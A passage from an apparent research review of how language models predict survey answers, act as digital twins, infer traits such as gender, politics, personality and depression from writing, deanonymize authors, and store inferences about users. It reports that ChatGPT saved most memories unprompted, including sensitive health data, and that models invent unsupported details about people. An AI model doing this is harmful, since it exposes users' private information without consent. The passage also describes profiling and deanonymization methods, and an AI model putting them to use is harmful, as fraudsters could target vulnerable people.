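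They also exaggerated the connections. Where two scales correlated at 0.5 in the real answers, they typically correlated at about 0.7 in Gemini's. Liu and colleagues think this is because people answer carelessly or inconsistently and models don't. They found some support for this when they removed people who had answered very fast, but the correlations among the remaining 309 were only about 8% stronger, compared with 42% for Gemini. The design of the test probably explains part of the rest. Two people with identical Big Five answers may have very different levels of stress because one of them has just lost a job. The model has no information about such events, so its answers link stress to personality more closely than real people's do.

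Liu and colleagues conclude that models can precisely predict individuals' traits, which goes further than their main result. They compared patterns of correlation because Big Five scores are only partly related to other traits, which limits how well anyone could predict a single person's other traits from them. A model could reproduce the whole pattern of correlations and still be wrong about many of the 816 people.

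In their written reasoning, the models usually condensed the 20 answers into a short description, such as a sensitive person who worries a lot and expects the worst, and then worked from that. When the researchers supplied only the description, the models still reproduced most of the pattern. A few sentences about someone can therefore preserve much of the information a model can use.

### Polls without respondents

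Pollsters would save a lot of money if models could answer surveys in place of people. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions as simulated Americans with detailed profiles. Pew asked real people the same questions at about the same time. The two sets of results differed by 12 percentage points on average.

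The simulated public was too well informed and too uniform. Nearly all simulated respondents knew what the First Amendment protects, compared with 52% of real adults. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, but the real figure was 43%. No simulated respondent wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, a view that 11% of Americans hold. On a subset of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude made them look more moderate.

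A model can make these errors and still forecast experiments well, because an experiment measures a difference. The simulated poll put approval of President Trump at 46% when the real figure was 34%. Suppose a message would lower real approval from 34% to 31%, and a model predicted a fall from 46% to 43%. Both of the model's figures would be 12 points too high, but it would correctly predict that the message lowers approval by 3 points.

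Newer models have done better in Europe. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small purpose-built system with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which received some example answers first. The Claude models correctly predicted which way groups differed 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model using demographic facts. On new questions, Opus 5.5 put about 3% of answers in the wrong category overall. This error is much lower than Pew's, though the two studies measured error differently and asked about different things.

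### Right about the group, wrong about its members

A model can predict a group's average perfectly and still predict its individual members poorly. In an invented example, five people rate a proposed law from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). A model predicts their ratings twice, first with no information about them and then with a profile of each person.

| | Anna | Ben | Chloe | David | Ella | Average |
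|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Prediction without profiles | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction with profiles | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Both predictions get the group average exactly right but are off by 2 points on average for individuals. The errors cancel out across the group, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what Ben thinks. The model's prediction for Ben is less accurate with his profile than without it.

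Predictions that use the profiles correlate with the real ratings at 0.20, so the profiles contain some information about the ratings. The two people with the highest predicted ratings gave an average rating of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the two with the lowest.

Researchers can easily mistake a model's knowledge of a group for knowledge of the individuals in it. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy had GPT-4 write personality questions based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, and predict the average answer to each. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, the predictions correlated with the average answers of 600 people at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. The researchers caution that these correlations don't show the questions measure differences between people.

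### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives a large amount of information about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to ask 1,052 Americans about their life stories and their views on society for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

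The first version of the study became well known for reporting that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own earlier answers. The researchers have since revised the paper and rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5. The model predicted 60.4% of the answers correctly when given only demographic facts, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview and other survey answers. The people themselves repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

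Scores relative to people's own consistency look more impressive than they are, because always choosing the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of that consistency. Measured more fairly, from that baseline, the best twins closed about two thirds of the gap to people's own consistency, which is still a substantial gain. This gain didn't extend to the economic games that participants played for real money, where predictions were no better with two hours of interview than with demographic facts alone.

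Toubia and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, spending and other topics. The twins correctly predicted about 72% of answers held back from the same surveys, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that companies already collect records suitable for building such twins through loyalty schemes and repeated customer surveys.

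Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing the news, and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only 0.20. Accuracy, defined as one minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 0.748. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, so adding the person's hundreds of other answers hardly improved accuracy. Those answers did help the twins rank people, raising the correlation from 0.15 with demographic facts alone to 0.20.

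Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation with any set-up was 0.23. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1, even though it was trained on human choices. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with the full personal records, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers apparently contain little that would help predict these outcomes, so a weak model doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

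The twins differed less from one another than real people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also too rational, and their knowledge of psychology could lead to errors. One study tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option they get if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous published experiment but none in a newly designed one. They may have been repeating a textbook result without applying the same bias to an unfamiliar situation.

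The two sets of results probably differ largely because the twins had to predict different things. Someone who spends two hours describing their family, faith and politics reveals a good deal about how they would answer a survey on those subjects, even after the researchers remove questions that overlap with the interview. The new studies often asked for reactions to unfamiliar things, which are hard to predict from a person's history. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, so some of the difference may come from improvements in the models.

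A study in *Scientific Reports* found a similar weakness outside the United States. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that 27 models tried to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 invented social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, less than the 79.3% they would have scored by always guessing the most common reactions. In a follow-up that asked only whether people would like or dislike a post, the best models scored about 65.5% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. Giving the models more detailed profiles of the participants barely helped.

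Newer models vary widely in how well they predict what a particular person would do. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 11 fictional characters with 1,000 memories each. The models choose which of four responses a character would give in a new situation. On a set of 150 questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 80.8% for psychology students who read the same memories. Some other models did only slightly better than chance. Real people may be harder to predict than these characters, who were designed to have consistent personalities.

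### Predicting an answer and changing a mind

A model can predict what someone thinks without being able to change it. It might predict almost perfectly how lifelong party members will vote, but the facts that make their votes predictable also suggest that they won't change them. Undecided voters are harder to predict and may be much easier to persuade.

To choose the best message for one person, a persuader has to predict how that person's responses to different messages would differ. Researchers can't check such a prediction directly, because once Anna has read an appeal based on fear, nobody can find out how she would have reacted to an appeal based on hope if she had read that first. Experimenters work around this by giving the messages to different groups and comparing the averages. As a result, almost all the evidence that models can predict the effects of messages is about groups,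 while the twin studies mostly test whether a model can predict a person's answers.

The forecasts of experiments come closest to a test of practical persuasion, since many of the experiments tried to change people's views. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages could still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. That person would need no information about individual readers. But it is easier to change what people say they intend to do than what they do, and the person would still have to get the posts to readers.

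None of these studies shows that a profile would make the chosen message more effective.

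## Tests of what models can tell about a person from their writing

Researchers build digital twins from long interviews or hundreds of survey answers, but a chatbot usually has only what its user types, and a fraudster may have only a few public posts. To measure how much a model can infer from such text, researchers collect writing by people whose age, politics or personality they already know, ask the model to guess these traits, and check its guesses.

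Models are good at inferring basic facts such as a writer's gender and country, and they can sometimes identify an anonymous writer. They are less accurate at inferring personality. Researchers have done much less testing of the traits a manipulator would most like to know, such as loneliness, distress and gullibility, and the results on real people are weak so far.

### The first tests

Research on language models and privacy used to focus on whether a model would repeat personal details memorised in training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) studied what models could infer about the writers of Reddit posts. Mislav Balunović, one of the researchers, says in Tech.co's *AI Chatbots Already Know Everything About You, Like It or Not* that the best models were almost as accurate as humans and at least a hundred times faster and cheaper. Larger models did consistently better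 than smaller ones.

The researchers compared the models' answers with what human investigators could discover about the writers. If a clue misled both the investigator and the model, the test would count the model's wrong answer as correct. The researchers also tested two defences, removing identifying details from the text and training models to behave safely, and found both ineffective. They warned that a chatbot could also draw out personal information by asking questions that seem harmless.

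*Language Models Model Us* used essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid, along with facts the writers had given about themselves. It gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words by each person and asked questions such as whether the writer was male or female. It left out profiles with words that gave away the answer.

| Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
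| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

About 93% of the writers were straight, so a program that always answered "straight" would have been 26 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5. A trait's rarity also makes it hard to find the people who have it. Suppose that 7% of people have a trait, and that a model classifies 67% of people correctly whether they have it or not. Out of 1,000 people, the model would pick out 47 of the 70 who have the trait and 307 of the 930 who don't, so only 13% of the people it picked would have the trait.

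GPT-3.5's training data might also have included the dating profiles. To check this, the researchers tested the model on student essays written too recently to be in that data. Its accuracy at guessing gender fell from 90% on the profiles to 80% on the essays. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the students were also writing on set topics and had less reason to talk about themselves.

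Psychologists ran similar tests for the Big Five personality traits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's traits from their Facebook status updates, and the estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. Programs trained specifically for the task did about as well. On several traits the models were more accurate for women and for younger people.

A chatbot can also ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), researchers told a chatbot to steer the conversation toward subjects that reveal personality. The correlations averaged 0.44 and ranged from about 0.25 to 0.64. At 0.44, a guess about which of two random people is higher on a trait would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the Facebook estimates.

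### Age, gender and country

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 34.5% of the users' 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education. Users rarely stated their age or gender outright.

The researchers removed the messages in which people described themselves in demographic terms, with phrases like "as a single mother". They then asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to infer the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

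When the model judged that a user was a woman, it was right 76% of the time (its precision), but it recognised only 50% of the women (its recall). A model can raise its precision by answering only in clear cases, but this lowers its recall. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either figure is low.

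The table gives F1 scores averaged across the groups, with larger groups counting for more.

| Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | Conventional program | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model could often identify a person's country and gender from the first 5% of their history. Language partly explains the result for country, since Brazilians could be recognized by their Portuguese. The model was barely better than the conventional program at identifying age.

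The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In explaining its answers, it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over, so it would not have helped a fraudster looking for older victims.

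Some of the Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Their chats were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while their searches were better for gender, religion and income. Income and voting preference were the hardest to infer from any source, with best F1 scores of 0.62 for income and 0.52 for voting preference.

### Politics

Models have done better at inferring Americans' politics, in a test with only two possible answers. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 Debate.org users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they classified by whether their comments were popular in a conservative forum or a Democratic one. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

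The researchers were most interested in what people wrote about subjects other than politics. For Reddit, they combined each person's comments in a forum into one text. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it judged non-political texts one at a time. It also rated its confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5, and taking a majority vote among its most confident judgements about each person raised the score to 0.80. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org.

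Combining many weak guesses can produce a fairly good one. If each guess is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven guesses is right about 75% of the time. Errors about one person are rarely independent, but discarding GPT-4o's least confident judgements made up for some of this. Its most confident judgements scored above 0.8, while its least confident were close to chance.

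Some subjects reveal much more than others. On Debate.org, arguments about religion (with a score of 0.74) were almost as informative as arguments about politics (0.75). Science and health came next, while sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The model was also more confident about texts that mentioned Taylor Swift or Tesla, which are now associated with one political side or the other.

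The Reddit test was probably easier than the task a campaign would face. The researchers chose people whose comments fellow partisans had approved of, and human readers classified a sample of the comments with 85% accuracy on average. The test left out undecided voters, whom a campaign would most like to find.

### Putting a name to an anonymous writer

A model can sometimes recognise an author by style alone. *Language Models Model Us* mentions a case where the base version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. That percentage is the model's confidence in one answer, and doesn't show how often it would be right about other writers. Gwern has also published an enormous amount online, so the model was trained on much more of his writing than most people's.

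Most people are easier to identify from the facts they mention. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that collect clues from a person's posts, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby, and search for people who match them. The systems compare the most likely candidates and give an answer only when their confidence in a match is high enough. A skilled investigator would use the same clues but might need hours. In the paper's tests, a system that searched the web cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

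The researchers mostly used people who had made their identity public, to avoid exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The system named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. This means that 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and that it correctly identified 67% of the users (its recall).

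The researchers also tested the system on people whose names had been withheld. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran the system on the 33 who had discussed past research that someone could look up. It appears to have identified nine of them (27% of the 33, or 7% of all 125) and named the wrong person twice. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so they are not certain of the count.

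In larger tests, the researchers gave the system two collections of profiles and asked it to find pairs that belonged to the same person. At 90% precision, it found up to 68% of the people it was looking for, while the best older method found almost none. The older method came from research that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It works on structured data such as lists of ratings, while a language model can work directly on ordinary posts.

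In one of these tests, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for the older method. In another, it matched people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit with their comments in specialised ones. With the threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found only 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

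These results probably overstate how many truly anonymous people the system could find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is unlikely to have been careful about what else they revealed. In most of the tests, the pool was also certain to contain the person's other profile, which a real attacker could not count on.

Suppose, for example, that the system looks for 1,000 people who are all in the pool, with 68% recall and 90% precision. It names 680 correctly and about 76 wrongly. Now suppose only 100 of them are in the pool, so it names 68 correctly. If it still names about 76 wrongly, more than half of the names it gives are wrong. A stalker with one target could check the result by hand, but a government using the system on thousands of critics would wrongly accuse many people.

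A manipulator who identifies someone by name may also be able to look up the person's employer, relatives and home town, which leaves less to infer from their writing.

### Personality

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in research from the Swiss university ETH Zurich titled *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 people in the United States and Britain, who also took a personality test. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, May 2026) reported that AI could infer the ChatGPT users' personality traits with up to 61% accuracy.

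The researchers made the predictions with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, rather than ChatGPT. They trained it to place people in one of three categories for each trait. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if the categories were equally common, but always choosing the most common category could do much better if they were uneven. An accuracy of 61% therefore means little unless we know how many people belonged in each category.

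Interia's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, a Polish account of the study, reports that accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data. Cögendez and colleagues conclude only that the predictions beat random guessing in multiple cases. Their main example is extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% better than the baseline. This is a relative improvement, so from a baseline of 33% it would raise accuracy to about 48%.

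Press accounts partly disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios?* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the opposite end of neuroticism, so the accounts differ only about agreeableness and extraversion. This may be because one ranks traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline. A model can have high accuracy on agreeableness just because most people fall into the same category.

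The subject of a conversation affected what the model could learn from it. Noé Zufferey, who led the research, told reporters that chats about personal relationships reveal more about extraversion, while chats about religion reveal more about conscientiousness. He thought religious chats did so because they often raise questions of duty. The model's predictions also improved with longer chat histories.

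Larger models have also done badly, though one might get more out of the same chats. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) assembled 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They asked GPT-4.1 Mini and two other models to estimate each person's answers to a ten-question personality test and their overall Big Five scores.

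No correlation was higher than 0.27. For the overall traits, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. The models gave much the same scores when they read an interview again, so their errors were mostly consistent rather than random. With only about 100 tokens of text, most correlations were below 0.06. They were higher with 1,000 tokens, but using the full interview did not raise them further.

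Wright, Ringwald and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. Some participants had recorded whatever passed through their minds, and others had kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, estimated the participants' traits from this material without any special training.

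The models' scores matched people's own questionnaire answers at least as well as several established methods did, including asking someone else to rate the person. Averaging the scores from several models worked best. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental health, so the models had learned more than how people describe themselves on a questionnaire.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because they used different material. A person who says whatever comes to mind, or describes each day as it happens, may reveal more of their usual habits than someone who answers an interviewer's questions about a difficult period. Zhu and colleagues measured each trait with only two questions, and an unreliable questionnaire lowers the correlation that even a perfect judge could achieve. They also removed punctuation and filler phrases from the transcripts, which may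 have destroyed some clues.

Training a model for the task might also help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared ways of scoring personality from people's written answers to open questions. Language models without special training did worst, and more customised models agreed better with people's own ratings. A company could persuade some of its customers to take a personality quiz, train a model on their answers, and then apply it to the rest of its customers.

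### Loneliness, distress and credulity

A swindler may care more about whether someone is lonely, desperate or easily fooled than about whether they are open to new ideas. Loneliness and distress can change within weeks, so an estimate based on old posts may be out of date.

The largest test on real chats gave a weak result. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared 187,093 conversations by 766 people with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms made more use of "I", "me" and absolute terms such as "always" and "never". They also used ChatGPT late at night noticeably more often.

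These differences were of little use for identifying individuals. A program that predicted depression from the language of the chats had an AUROC of 0.591, which means it would score a randomly chosen person with at least moderate symptoms above a randomly chosen person without them about 59% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The researchers judged the predictions too weak for medical screening.

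The program's scores could still help a swindler who contacts people in bulk. If 20% of a group are depressed and the scores follow bell curves, about 30% of the people in the highest-scoring tenth would be depressed.

Models did much better in an experiment with simulated users. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with a chatbot. They told Claude to write casually, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. Another model then read the conversation and tried to recover 21 facts about the person, including how depressed they were, whether they took medication and what work they did.

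The model could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it tried to infer a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. The most distressed people revealed no more than the others, and longer conversations revealed no more than short ones.

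The simulation may have made the task easier. Claude had access to the whole profile while it wrote, and it may have expressed depression in typical phrases that another model would easily recognise. Wang and colleagues found a similar amount of disclosure overall in their conversations and in real counselling sessions, but this doesn't show that a model could assess real people equally well. The subject matter also helps to explain the gap, because the simulated users had come to talk about their troubles, whereas the ChatGPT histories also contained requests for help with other things.

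In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*, Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of loneliness in telephone interviews with 310 older people. They used conventional methods, such as counting types of words, and did not test a large language model. Lonelier people talked less about others and expressed more uncertainty. Predictions from the words alone correlated with loneliness scores at 0.28, and adding the sound of the voice raised the correlation only to 0.30.

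Among white participants, lonelier people used more negative language, as measured by word lists, but the same lists showed no significant link between word use and loneliness among Black participants. Khandode and colleagues think the lists miss some of the ways different cultures express emotion. A system that relied on the lists would overlook some lonely people and might wrongly identify others as lonely.

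Such tests leave out much of what a manipulator would want to know. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on young people's conversations on social media, notes that researchers still commonly judge models by how closely their output matches a label or a person's own report. Two people with the same depression score may have different troubles, such as debt or divorce, and a manipulator would approach them differently.

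There is even less evidence about credulity. *Language Models Model Us* argues that inferring credulity and trust matters much more than inferring demographics, but it doesn't test whether models can infer them, because those traits are harder to measure. The closest result comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose questionnaire asked people whether they were generally trusting. The models did better on this question than on most of the others, but the correlation was no higher than 0.27.

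Being trusting is also different from being easy to fool. A trusting person may check facts carefully, and someone who distrusts banks and doctors may believe a stranger who distrusts them too. People may not know how gullible they are, so a questionnaire is a poor way to measure this. Researchers could instead recruit people who agree to take part in research on simulated scams, have a model predict who will fall for one, and then run it.

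A manipulator with access to someone's chats may not need to infer their state of mind, because people often describe it. In the chat histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, mental state, personality and mood were the third most common kind of personal information, appearing in roughly 50,000 messages. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more depressive symptoms were more likely to talk to ChatGPT about loneliness, relationships and their mental health.

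## What models store about their users, inside the network and in memory

A model that can guess a stranger's income when a researcher asks may also form such a guess when nobody asks. If a chatbot recommends a hostel to one user and a five-star hotel to another, it may have guessed how much money each has, or it may just be reacting to words in their messages. Researchers look for such guesses in the network's activity while it processes a conversation. They also read the notes about users that products such as ChatGPT save as ordinary text for use in later chats.

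### Linear probes

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, so to find out whether they contain, say, the user's gender, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Using activations from many conversations where they know the user's gender, they adjust the probe's weights until it mostly gets the answer right, leaving the language model unchanged. Then they test the probe on new conversations.

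Suppose a probe reads three activations instead of thousands. A message produces the activations 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe has learned the weights 1, 0.5 and −2. The score is the weighted sum, 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, converts this to a 62% probability that the user is, for example, a woman. A probe this simple can compute little by itself, so if it does well on new conversations, the network had probably already done most of the inference.

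Researchers can also use the weights to change how the model answers, which they call steering. If they add a multiple of the weights to the activations while the model is writing, it tends to answer as if the user were a woman, and if they subtract it, as if the user were a man.

In 2024 a Harvard group led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg used both techniques on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. The group trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and built a live display that showed users the model's apparent estimates of these traits. Nineteen people tried it, and the estimates were right about 55% of the time early in a chat and about 80% later on. Users could also edit an estimate, and the chatbot's answers changed to match.

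In a talk, Viégas (2024) reported that a probe distinguished upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy. Probes were less accurate on 19 real people, probably because they were trained on artificial conversations with clearer clues.

### What later studies found in the network

A name or job title alone can be enough for a model to guess a user's demographic traits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four open models using 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user's traits from the other person's. The researchers then tested the probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation.

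In the French model Magistral, a probe could distinguish typically male first names from typically female ones almost perfectly. In the three larger models, the probes' gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each American job. The scores for class correlated less closely with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. The fourth model, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could check where its associations might come from. Its gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among people described in those jobs in its training text. A model with these associations will tend to represent a male nurse as a woman until he gives it other clues.

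Probes trained on messages with explicit clues about the user can fail on real chats. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes and tested them on three open models. The F1 scores were 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but about 0.4 on a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on the mixture scored about 0.7 on it. For the mixture, an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's own belief about the user, even if that belief was false.

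To extract this opinion, Holmov and colleagues gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, mood and trust in AI. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and insert them into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. The training goal was for the copy to give the same answers about the user as the original. The copy had no other information about the conversation, so its answers had to come from the 128 numbers, which researchers could then read or edit.

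On average, these summaries show that all three models tend to assume the user is a European man with a middling income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions had high confidence, and the researchers think the other traits reflect the chats they used.

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, but the research organisation Transluce has trained language models, called decoders, to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a decoder's answers with the assumptions a model made when it wrote something about the user, such as an imaginary obituary. On real conversations, the decoder matched the gender the model assumed 73% of the time. It was less reliable for learning about the users themselves, matching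 their actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers simply asked the model.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, developed a related tool that can also reveal what a model has encoded about its user. Answers from such tools need checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a decoder trained on too few or too similar examples may memorise superficial links between activations and descriptions.

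### The notes ChatGPT keeps

Saved memories are easier to inspect than activations because they are plain sentences. The GDPR, the European data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data and donated it to research. The records of 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 memories.

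ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without being asked. The other 4% followed a request that contained a word such as "remember" or "save". Dash and colleagues list only English search terms, but 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages, so the real share of requested memories may be somewhat higher.

About 52% of the memories contained psychological information. One recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user feared failure, especially in big career decisions. But the category was broad. Nearly three quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, while 14% (about 7% of all memories) recorded an emotion.

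The researchers also found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories. About 7% of the memories contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often about health, and 54% of the participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled the memories. On a sample, its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for psychological content but 74% for personal data, so the figures for personal data are less reliable.

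GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, another 14% as following logically from it, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not certain. Dash and colleagues also give a figure of 84% for memories grounded in the user's words, but this looser test measures how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history.

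Anyone who gets into such an account can read in a few minutes what might take days to piece together from the chats. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to refer to all of a user's past conversations, so the memories are not the only record.

### Invented details

Models are less careful when a task leaves room for invention. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary people and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked every claim about the person against the three facts. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims lacked adequate support. Most of these were invented outright, and the rest relied on stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a minimalist apartment.

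Some of the tasks could hardly be done without making unsupported claims. Knowing that a stranger climbs rocks and has a cat isn't enough to describe her apartment, and 58% of the claims in the models' descriptions were unsupported, compared with 27% when the task was to choose a birthday present. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers were wrong. The models could tell sound inferences from unsound ones much better than their personalised writing suggests.

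A guess in a dating profile does little damage if the system doesn't store it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot with two invented people to see what happens when a system keeps its guesses. Each model started with three facts about a person, then received a new message and updated a stored profile in each of eight rounds. By the last round, two models had stored more than 120 inferred attributes per person.

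| Model | Inferred attributes after round 1 | After round 8 | Entries removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6% |

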